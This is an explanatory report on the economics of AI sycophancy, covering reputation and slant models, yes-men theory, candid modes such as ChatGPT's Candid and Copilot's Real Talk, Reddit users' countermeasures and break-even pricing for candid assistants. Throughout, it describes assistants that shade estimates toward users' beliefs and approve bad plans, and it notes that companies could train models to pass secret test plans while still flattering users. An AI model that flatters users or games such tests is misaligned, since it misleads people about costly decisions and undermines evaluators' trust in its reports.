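Without any checks, the company stops at 26.3% because the baker judges an answer by how often each kind of assistant would give it. The actual assistant's honest answers typically differ from the baker's guess by 7.1 points, compared with 8.9 points for an assistant as good as advertised. Increasing each difference by 26% makes the actual assistant's answers look like those of the advertised one. Increasing it by 60%, which would turn an honest answer of 25% into 28%, would produce too many extreme answers and reveal that the assistant isn't as good as advertised.

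Checking at a constant rate, where the baker is equally likely to check any answer, reduces exaggeration but never removes it. A check tends to hurt the company, because a less precise assistant's answers are farther from the truth. But the company can't avoid checks by changing what the assistant says, so it can only decide how much to distort. A small distortion makes the assistant look better in proportion to the distortion's size, but increases the error that a check reveals only in proportion to its square. The company therefore gains from some exaggeration even if the baker checks every answer.

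The direction can reverse if the baker checks surprising answers more often, because the company can then avoid checks by keeping answers close to 20%. The calculation is simplest when the company advertises almost perfect reliability. In that case, Cheng and Reshidi show that it picks the answer with the lowest value of

chance of a check × (remaining uncertainty + distortion²)

The remaining uncertainty is the variance of the honest answer's error, which is 50 in this example. The distortion is how far the answer given is from the honest answer, which is 25%. Suppose the baker checks 20% of answers that match the guess exactly, and that this share rises by 2 percentage points for every point of difference between the answer and the guess.

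| Answer | Chance of a check | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **25%, the honest answer** | 30% | 0.30 · 50 = 15.0 |
| **23%** | 26% | 0.26 · (50 + 4) = 14.0 |
| **20%, the baker's own guess** | 20% | 0.20 · (50 + 25) = 15.0 |

The best answer is close to 23%, so the company softens the bad news by about 2 points even though the baker gets no pleasure from agreement. Repeating the baker's guess would lead to the fewest checks, but each check would reveal a larger error.

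Sycophancy is not guaranteed if the company advertises a lower precision. At the original advertised precision of 4, some answers are certain to be sycophantic if the baker checks fewer than about 19% of expected answers and nearly all of the others. Cheng and Reshidi's own illustration uses weights of 0.3 and 0.97, and the user checks at most a quarter of answers. The company then shades about 85% of answers towards the user's view and exaggerates the most surprising ones.

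Someone who only wanted the best estimate would have little reason to check this way, because bold answers are more likely to come from the more reliable assistant. But checking surprising answers makes sense if acting on them would be more disruptive. The baker can carry on after an answer near 20%, but 35% might mean rewriting the whole plan.

If this theory is right, a company could stop training on thumbs-up ratings and still have a reason to flatter users. That reason disappears as the assistant's actual reliability approaches what the company advertises, so publishing its accuracy for each subject might help more than urging users to check everything. However, Cheng and Reshidi present no data on how companies set their policies or how users check answers. Their model shows that flattery can arise even when users have no preference for agreement, but it doesn't show that today's flattery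 arose this way.

### Newspapers and yes-men

Whether a concern for reputation leads to flattery also depends on the kind of question. Gentzkow and Shapiro study reports on questions with only two possible answers. Suppose the baker is 70% sure that the plan will succeed, and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or ordinary, meaning right 80% of the time. An excellent assistant predicts success 70% of the time. An ordinary one that reports honestly does so less often:

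0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 62%

A prediction of success therefore raises the chance that the assistant is excellent from 50% to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.62), or 53%, and a prediction of failure lowers it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.38), or 44%. The company gains by having the assistant agree, even though the baker reasons correctly and wants only the truth.

An ordinary assistant reveals that it is ordinary by contradicting the baker too often on yes-or-no questions, but by staying too close to the baker's guess on estimates. Together, the two theories suggest that asking "How many subscribers will cancel?" may get a less flattering answer than asking "Will my plan work?", at least when users check all answers equally often.

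Gentzkow and Shapiro also predict less slant when the truth comes out quickly, as with weather forecasts and sport, and more when it comes out late or never, as with reports on foreign wars. As evidence, they note that local sports columnists don't excessively favour their own teams when predicting results. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern loosely, since Claude was most sycophantic about spirituality and relationships, where events seldom prove an adviser wrong.

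Their most direct challenge to the argument is that competition can reduce slant, because a rival's report may expose an error. This depends on users seeing both reports. If the baker asks only one assistant, he or she won't see a rival's objection to the plan.

Yes-men in companies have a different motive. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) studies workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's personal judgment. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains, the boss wants the worker to put effort into estimating some number but can check the answer only against the boss's own rough estimate. The boss can therefore reward only answers close to that estimate, which encourages workers to report what they think the boss believes.

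The baker creates the same problem by rating an assistant before the results are known, because they can only compare its forecast with their own. The worker flatters because of how the boss measures performance, not out of concern for reputation, so a different measure could remove the incentive.

Prendergast shows that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. An AI company could do the equivalent by ignoring ratings on questions whose answers the rater can't know. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that well-designed contracts can get workers both to make an effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, AI companies could use feedback and still have an honest assistant, but they would need to design the feedback more carefully than a thumbs-up button allows.

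### Competition among biased assistants

Competition could also help users if rival assistants had different biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each biased towards the drugs of the company that provides it. No single model shares the doctor's goals, but if every drug company has a model, the biases cancel out on average, leaving the shared aim of treating patients well.

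Collina and colleagues prove that competition can serve the doctor almost as well as an unbiased model would, provided that some weighted mix of the companies' goals comes close to the doctor's own. This holds even if the doctor tests all the models and signs up with only the best one, because each company has to offer better advice to win the contract.

Flattery probably fails this condition. Suppose one company gains one unit whenever its assistant agrees with the baker, and another gains two. Any weighted average of these gains is between one and two, never zero, so no mix of them is neutral. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared leaned towards the user, which suggests that their biases mostly add up instead of cancelling. A single company that gained from correcting users could change this, such as one selling to employers who want fewer mistakes.

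The proof also assumes that users can work out how much each assistant would benefit them. An employer can estimate this by testing assistants on old problems with known answers. Someone who tries three assistants for ten minutes each and picks the most pleasant one would reward flattery, however many companies were competing.

### Reputation and the courts

The claim that nothing else restrains companies is the easiest to reject. After people publicly mocked the flattery, OpenAI withdrew an update that its own test users had liked. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the company said that problems with a model's behaviour should block its release, as other safety risks do.

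Reputation works best against flattery that looks absurd in a screenshot, such as calling a terrible idea genius, which can embarrass a company within hours. If an assistant gives three good arguments for the baker's plan but leaves out the delivery costs, the reply looks sensible, and only someone who did the sums would object. Public embarrassment may therefore push companies from obvious praise towards subtly one-sided arguments, which can cost the baker just as much money.

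Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm that doesn't reduce their sales. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm from deceptive AI unless a court holds the company liable. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and El and Zou suggest that the made-up claim about silicone could break that law.

It is easier to prove that a claim about a watch case is false than that praise for a business plan is excessive, because the praise is an opinion and the baker made the final decision. A company that advertised its assistant as impartial while training it to agree might be easier to hold liable, because a court could compare the advertisement with the training. The eight states suing OpenAI object to ChatGPT's agreeableness more broadly, but their case centres on harm to teenagers, so even a victory might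 do little to protect adults from praise for bad business plans.

Public embarrassment and legal risk therefore seem more likely to limit extreme flattery than to produce candid assistants. That would help explain why models have stayed sycophantic since 2024 without becoming noticeably more so. Another possible explanation is that companies already give users the amount of agreement they like. If the lawsuits failed and the public lost interest, companies would add more flattery under the first explanation but leave it unchanged under the second.

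## Whether candid assistants could be sold to a separate group of buyers

If companies have settled near the amount of agreement that most users like, the people who want less agreement are a possible market. They may be a large minority, since only 54.6% of participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment picked the sycophantic assistant.

A company can reach buyers who want a candid assistant in three ways. It can add a setting to its existing assistant, so everyone buys the same product but some people get blunter answers. It can sell a separate model or brand at its own price. Or it can sell to organisations, whose managers decide how the assistant treats their staff.

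### Candid settings in late 2026

OpenAI added a personality called Candid to ChatGPT in November 2025, along with the GPT-5.1 model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) explains that paying users got the update first, but that OpenAI intended it for everyone. OpenAI's help pages describe Candid as direct and encouraging, with less small talk and clear warnings about risks and gaps. They recommend it for "gut checks on plans, drafts, or decisions", which is what the baker needs.

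It is less clear whether Candid changes the verdict or only the wording. OpenAI says that a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates. The help pages show how each personality answers nine sample requests. When someone asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the default answer begins "Technically… maybe" and the Candid one "Short answer: not really", so the emphasis shifts a little. But none of the nine requests describes a bad plan, so they don't show whether Candid would mention the baker's $11 loss when the default would leave it out.

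In December 2025 OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm to ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can therefore ask for an assistant that is both candid and warm without buying a separate product. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026), a Spanish guide, explains how to change the personality of eight assistants, including Gemini, Claude and Grok. Some have permanent settings, while others work better with written instructions.

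No company appears to have published how many people use these settings. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, writes that most people have never opened the ones in ChatGPT, but gives no figures. If that is right, a very low number of Candid users would be weak evidence of low demand, because most people would not have known about the choice.

OpenAI seems to offer the settings to retain users. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that one style could not suit more than 800 million people, some of whom want extremely direct answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI hopes users will keep coming back if they can control the assistant's personality.

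### What happened to Real Talk

In October 2025, Microsoft launched Real Talk, a Copilot mode that "challenges assumptions with care", for signed-in adults in the United States (Microsoft, 2025). It released the mode worldwide in January, according to Windows Latest (2026), but had withdrawn it by early March. Microsoft told Windows Latest that Real Talk "was always an experiment" and that it would apply the lessons across Copilot instead of keeping a separate feature.

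This is weak evidence that people don't want candour. Microsoft gave no usage figures, and Real Talk also drew on what Copilot remembered about the user, adapted its writing style and let people see its reasoning. Users could have liked or disliked any of these. The mode also didn't test willingness to pay, because Microsoft didn't require a subscription for it.

At least one user missed the disagreement itself. In *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, Round Cat Rawlins (2026) praised the mode for pushing back and exposing logical flaws without being patronising. The post also includes a different explanation for the withdrawal. A member of Copilot's online community said Microsoft had paused Real Talk to focus on other priorities.

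Later events fit that explanation. In July 2026, the head of Copilot told staff to focus on "real work", according to GeekWire. In August, Microsoft began retiring group chats and removing Mico, an animated character, from voice conversations, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*. Neither feature involved disagreement, so Real Talk may have been one of the first features Microsoft cut in a general move away from companion-like ones.

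### What Reddit users do about flattery

Some users go to a lot of trouble to get less flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for 73 words and phrases. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by 54,014 people between July and December 2025.

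People tested ChatGPT for flattery by giving it deliberately weak business ideas, sending the same request to Claude or Gemini, or pretending to be someone else. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Other people learned to skim past the compliments, or stopped using ChatGPT for anything personal. One wrote that they had switched to Grok, which had impressed them by calling their offensive joke rude.

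Writing and testing instructions takes more effort than answering a survey, so it is better evidence of demand. But this evidence comes from Reddit users, who, as Noshin and colleagues acknowledge, tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than other people. The search terms favoured people already discussing flattery, though some, such as "letter" and "press", must also have brought in unrelated posts. The percentages come from counting words and do not measure the share of ChatGPT's users, or even of Reddit's, who want a candid assistant.

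Forum users were also divided. They expressed serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions, and positive feelings about it or related behaviour in about 10%. Some of those who valued validation were recovering from trauma, had low self-esteem or lacked support from others.

The study did not examine what anyone would pay. It found evidence of demand for candour, but many of the people who wanted it had already found a free way to get at least some of it, which could make it harder for a company to charge for it.

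### The break-even share

Suppose a company has *N* subscribers and is considering a separate candid version. Training, testing and supporting it would cost *F* a month, however many people bought it. A share *s* of subscribers would pay a premium of *m* dollars a month, and answering their questions would cost no more than before. The company breaks even when *s* · *N* · *m* = *F*, so the share it needs is

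*s* = *F* / (*N* · *m*)

If a candid version costs $2 million a month and buyers pay a $4 monthly premium for it, it needs 500,000 buyers to break even. How hard they are to find depends on the size of the company.

| Existing subscribers | Share who must buy the candid version |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100% |
| 5 million | 10% |
| 100 million, roughly as many as ChatGPT has | 0.5% |

*Invented costs and premium.*

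A very large company could therefore profit from a small minority of customers. It might still choose not to serve them, because the engineers maintaining a niche version could instead work on something every customer would notice. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT when perhaps 1% of paying customers still chose it each day.

A new company that sold only a candid assistant would earn the whole subscription price instead of just the premium for candor. But it would have to pay for everything else people expect, such as web search, memory and a phone app. It could save money by renting a model from a larger company, but then anyone else could rent the same model and give it the same instructions.

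### When an instruction does the same job

The $4 premium assumes that buyers can't get candour more cheaply. Let *v* be what candour is worth to a buyer each month, *q* the share of that value that a free setting or typed instruction provides, and *e* the cost of the effort involved. A buyer who uses the free method gains *q* · *v* − *e*. As long as that is worth the trouble, the most this person would pay for the separate version is

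*m* = *v* − (*q* · *v* − *e*) = (1 − *q*) · *v* + *e*

For the company with 5 million subscribers, with *v* at $4 and *e* at 20 cents a month, the premium shrinks quickly.

| Share of the value available free | Highest premium | Share of subscribers who must buy |
|---|---|---|
| No free method | $4.00 | 10% |
| 50% | $2.20 | 18% |
| 90% | $0.60 | 67% |
| 100% | $0.20 | 200%, which is impossible |

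*Invented figures.*

The company could leave the free setting out of its ordinary assistant, but it could hardly stop people from typing an instruction instead. An assistant that follows instructions well will follow a request to look for mistakes. OpenAI has made this even easier by designing its presets around how people already steered the model, according to SD Times.

The objective assistant in Naveed and Fain's experiments was an ordinary model with different instructions, which made it much more accurate under pressure. But most users are not researchers, and the advice they exchange on Reddit is more anecdotal. One person recommended starting an instruction with "Be" instead of "You are". Another compared ChatGPT to a toddler that responds better to being told what to do than what not to do. Some people felt that customising ChatGPT made it less intelligent.

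An instruction such as "challenge my ideas" can also go too far and produce a challenging assistant instead of a candid one. In the example from the start of the report, the candid assistant's advice was worth $205 per plan. Suppose an ordinary assistant with this instruction objects to 90% of wrong plans, compared with the candid assistant's 80%, but also to 40% of good ones, compared with 10%. Its advice is then worth

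0.3 · 0.9 · $1,000 − 0.7 · 0.4 · $500 = $130

or about 63% as much. At that level the highest premium is $1.66, and 24% of subscribers would have to buy the separate version. To justify the price, it would mainly have to raise fewer false alarms than a typed instruction does.

A candour setting is much easier to justify than a separate product. If it costs $50,000 a month to maintain, it pays for itself by keeping 2,500 people, or 0.05% of 5 million subscribers, who would otherwise have cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, ignoring the cost of serving them. This may be why companies have offered candour as a setting and not as a separately priced product.

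### Proving that an assistant is candid

Customers would struggle to tell that a paid version raises fewer false alarms, and a rival could rename its ordinary assistant "candid" at almost no cost. If buyers think only half the assistants sold under that name are genuine, a version worth $4 to them will sell for about $2. The company with 5 million subscribers would then need 20% of them to buy it, even if no free method existed. If it gave up, a larger share of the remaining "candid" assistants would be fakes, and buyers would have reason to pay even less.

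Reddit users invented tests in which they submit a deliberately bad idea. These tests expose an assistant that approves everything, but not one that objects to everything. To detect the second kind, users would also have to submit a sound plan, such as the baker's subscription at $45, and see whether the assistant accepts it.

A cleverer test is for the baker to submit the same plan in two separate chats, once as the baker's own and once as a competitor's. A candid assistant should reach the same verdict both times, and any difference shows how much it favours the person asking. The test doesn't show whether the verdict is right, though, and an assistant that remembers earlier chats might recognise the plan.

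### Switching candour off, or never buying it

Customers who have a candid assistant may not use it when they need it most. ChatGPT's users can change its personality from a menu, and the change applies to all their chats at once. A baker who dreads what it will say about a bank loan can switch off the Candid personality before asking.

Suppose someone makes 100 plans, 30 of which are wrong, and switches candour off for 15 of the 100. People may dread an answer because they already suspect a problem, so assume 12 of those 15 plans are wrong. The candid assistant would have saved $9,600 on the 12 wrong plans and cost $150 in false alarms on the other three. Switching candour off for these 15 plans therefore cuts the assistant's total value by 46%, from $20,500 to $11,050.

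A company could let users lock the candid setting on for a month. People who know they would be tempted to turn it off might welcome the lock, but they could still open a rival's app when they wanted comfort.

Other people would never buy a candid assistant, because they think they are rarely wrong. With the same figures, the assistant's advice is worth $850 · *p* − $50 per plan, where *p* is the chance that the plan is wrong. How much a person will pay depends on their own estimate of *p*.

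| | Chance of being wrong, by own estimate | True chance | What the advice seems to be worth | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious user** | 30% | 20% | $205 | $120 |
| **Overconfident user** | 5% | 50% | −$7.50 | $375 |

*Invented figures.*

The overconfident user would gain about three times as much as the cautious one but would not accept the assistant even for free. Some of the worst harm from sycophancy falls on people who are even less likely to look for correction. Someone whom ChatGPT has convinced that they made a historic mathematical discovery, for example, has no reason to look for the Candid setting. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are among the most vulnerable to constant validation.

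A separate candid version could make the ordinary one worse for the people who keep using it. Suppose 20% of raters choose the reply that approves a plan in 20% of comparisons, while the other 80% choose it in 65%. Together they choose it in 56% of comparisons, as in the earlier training example. If the first group moves to the candid version and its ratings are no longer used to train the ordinary one, that figure rises to 65%. With the weaker penalty from that example (β = 0.1), training would then produce an ordinary assistant that approves 99.8% of such plans instead of 92%. The company could prevent this by training the ordinary assistant on both groups' ratings.

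### Customers who buy agreement with their beliefs

Buyers may also sort themselves by what they believe instead of by how much they value accuracy. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer described how this can happen to newspapers in *The Market for News* (2005). Readers in their model dislike slanted reporting, but they also dislike reports that contradict what they believe. If the facts point to *d*, the reader believes *b* and the newspaper reports *n*, the reader's displeasure is

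χ · (*n* − *d*)² + φ · (*n* − *b*)²

where χ is how much the reader dislikes slant and φ is how much the reader dislikes contradiction. The report that displeases the reader least is an average of the facts and the belief, weighted by χ and φ. If the baker weighed the two equally, believed in 2,000 subscribers and faced evidence for 300, the most welcome answer would be 1,150.

Mullainathan and Shleifer show that when all readers share a belief, competing newspapers slant their reports in the same direction. Competition makes the papers cheaper but no more accurate. When readers disagree, the papers divide the market and each slants towards one side. With two papers and readers spread evenly between two extremes, each paper's slant suits an imaginary reader 1.5 times as far from the centre as the most extreme real one. Moving apart lets the papers compete less on price. A reader who buys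 both can still get a balanced picture.

The baker's problem is closer to the case of a shared belief, because almost everyone who asks about a plan hopes it is good. A second assistant would not help much, because it would also be biased towards the person asking.

Political questions are more like the case in which readers disagree. A company could advertise an assistant that "tells it like it is" and sell it to people who expect it to contradict their opponents. Rathje and colleagues found that people tend to see political disagreement as bias, so customers on each side could sincerely believe they were paying for candour while hearing mostly agreement, and their purchases would look to outsiders like strong demand for honest assistants.

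### When personalisation helps

An assistant with a memory can treat each user differently, whereas a newspaper prints the same edition for many readers. This could lead to flattery tailored to each user, but Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that personalization can also benefit users. They extend the earlier result about a doctor and rival drug companies to a market with many users. In their model, each company commits to how its assistant will converse, and each user then picks an assistant.

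In an example adapted from the paper's, two flour suppliers each have an assistant that knows which district could support a new bakery. Each supplier sells to a different baker. A supplier gains 1 if its own customer opens in the right district, and 3 if the other baker stays out of business for lack of information.

If the assistants must treat both bakers alike, the suppliers may both stay silent. Each then earns 3, while a supplier that revealed the district would inform both bakers and earn at most 1. If the assistants can treat the bakers differently, each supplier gains by informing its own customer without helping the other baker. Both bakers end up informed, and the suppliers earn only 1 each.

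More generally, Collina and colleagues prove that with personalised assistants, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly loyal assistant that knows only what all the relevant companies know. As before, the result requires that some weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to each user's own, and that users pick the assistant that helps them most and make the best use of its answers. It also requires that each company's interests are roughly a sum of separate interests in what each user does.

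The guarantee survives the arrival of new users with unusual preferences. It can fail when each company must offer everyone the same assistant.

The model's assumptions matter more than its theorem for whether candid assistants could be sold. Users in the model care only about their actions and the results, so none of them enjoys being agreed with. The companies care only about what users do, so they earn nothing from being chosen, whereas a real company earns subscription fees.

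Collina and colleagues also tested the condition on mixed interests with American opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Mixtures of models matched the groups' opinions better than the best single model, and adding models improved the match. Errors for the groups that were hardest to match were 5% to 20% above the average. But this test measures how closely the answers resemble what a group's members already think, so a market could pass it by giving each group its own slant, in Mullainathan and Shleifer's sense.

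### Employers, hospitals and software teams

An organisation is closer than an individual user to the careful buyer that Collina and colleagues assume. It suffers when an employee acts on a bad plan, so managers could keep a candid setting switched on for overconfident staff who would never have bought it themselves.

Organisations can also test assistants on old plans, as the baker could with last year's market stall, but they have many more plans to use. For example, a firm could ask several assistants to assess the original proposals for 20 projects that failed and 20 that succeeded.

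| Assistant | Failed projects it objects to | Successful projects it objects to |
|---|---|---|
| **Candid** | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **Objects to 31% of plans at random** | About 6 of 20 | About 6 of 20 |
| **Challenging** | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| **Fully sycophantic** | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

*Expected results, using the invented rates from earlier examples.*

The test would take a day, but the firm would have to remove any hint of how the projects ended and avoid well-known projects that could be in the models' training data.

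Firms could also gain enough from candid advice to justify a substantial premium. If 100 employees each made one plan a month like those in the earlier example, candid advice would be worth $20,500 a month to the firm. A premium of $10 per employee would cost $1,000.

There is little evidence of what organisations pay for candour. They do pay for criticism in other forms. Companies hire auditors, software teams buy tools that look for faults in code, and hospitals install systems that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions. But these purchases don't show how much more an organisation would pay for a candid assistant than for an ordinary one. The business half of OpenAI's revenue doesn't either, since those customers are also paying for many other things.

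OpenAI seems to treat personal style mainly as a consumer feature. In May 2026 it gave enhanced personalisation to individual subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans before business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Security or administrative reasons could also explain that order.

When an organisation buys software that disagrees with its staff, the staff may ignore it, as has happened in hospitals. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Ignoring most of them was partly reasonable, because many were of little use to the clinicians.

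Rare errors make this problem much worse. When 30% of plans are wrong, about 77% of the candid assistant's objections are justified. If only 2% of prescriptions are wrong and the assistant is just as accurate, the share falls to

0.02 · 0.8 / (0.02 · 0.8 + 0.98 · 0.1) = 14%

Six out of seven warnings would be false alarms. For 77% of warnings to be justified again, the assistant would have to object to fewer than one in 200 correct prescriptions instead of one in ten. If a hospital asked only for more disagreement, its doctors would learn to ignore the assistant.

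Managers can also dislike being contradicted. The executive who signs the contract may first test the assistant on a favourite strategy, and may want it to correct other people only. Staff who dislike the official assistant can ask ChatGPT the same question on their phones. The best customers are probably organisations whose products fail visibly, such as software teams, because when a program crashes everyone can see that it is faulty, whatever the manager hoped.

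### Stock research and Consumer Reports

Investors have long had a financial reason to want candid advice. Around 2000, American investment banks published research on companies they also hoped to earn fees from, and their analysts seldom recommended selling. In a 2003 settlement with regulators, ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, including $432.5 million to buy independent research for their customers over five years.

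Customers received the independent reports free, so the settlement did not test what they would have paid. It showed that regulators were unwilling to leave the supply of independent research to customer demand alone. Independent firms had to compete with research that the banks gave away with their other services, much as a paid candid assistant would have to compete with a free setting for candor. The settlement guaranteed the firms income only until 2009, when the requirement expired.

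Consumer Reports is a more encouraging precedent. The American nonprofit buys and tests products such as cars and dishwashers, accepts no advertising from their makers, and is funded largely by subscriptions and donations. Ordinary people will evidently pay a few dollars a month for judgments they trust.

Consumer Reports is an imperfect comparison for a candid assistant because it criticises manufacturers' products, not its subscribers' own plans. Most readers consult the magazine before they buy, when bad news can still save them money and they have little pride to lose. Someone who asks an assistant about opening a bakery may have already spent months imagining it, and so has more pride to lose.

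A closer equivalent to Consumer Reports would be an organisation that tests assistants. It could publish how often each one objects to wrong plans and how often it objects to good ones, which would let a company prove that its assistant is candid. The organisation might struggle to earn much from this, because one subscriber could tell everyone else which assistant came first. It would also have to keep the plans it uses in its tests secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise companies could train their assistants to be candid about those plans but still flatter users.
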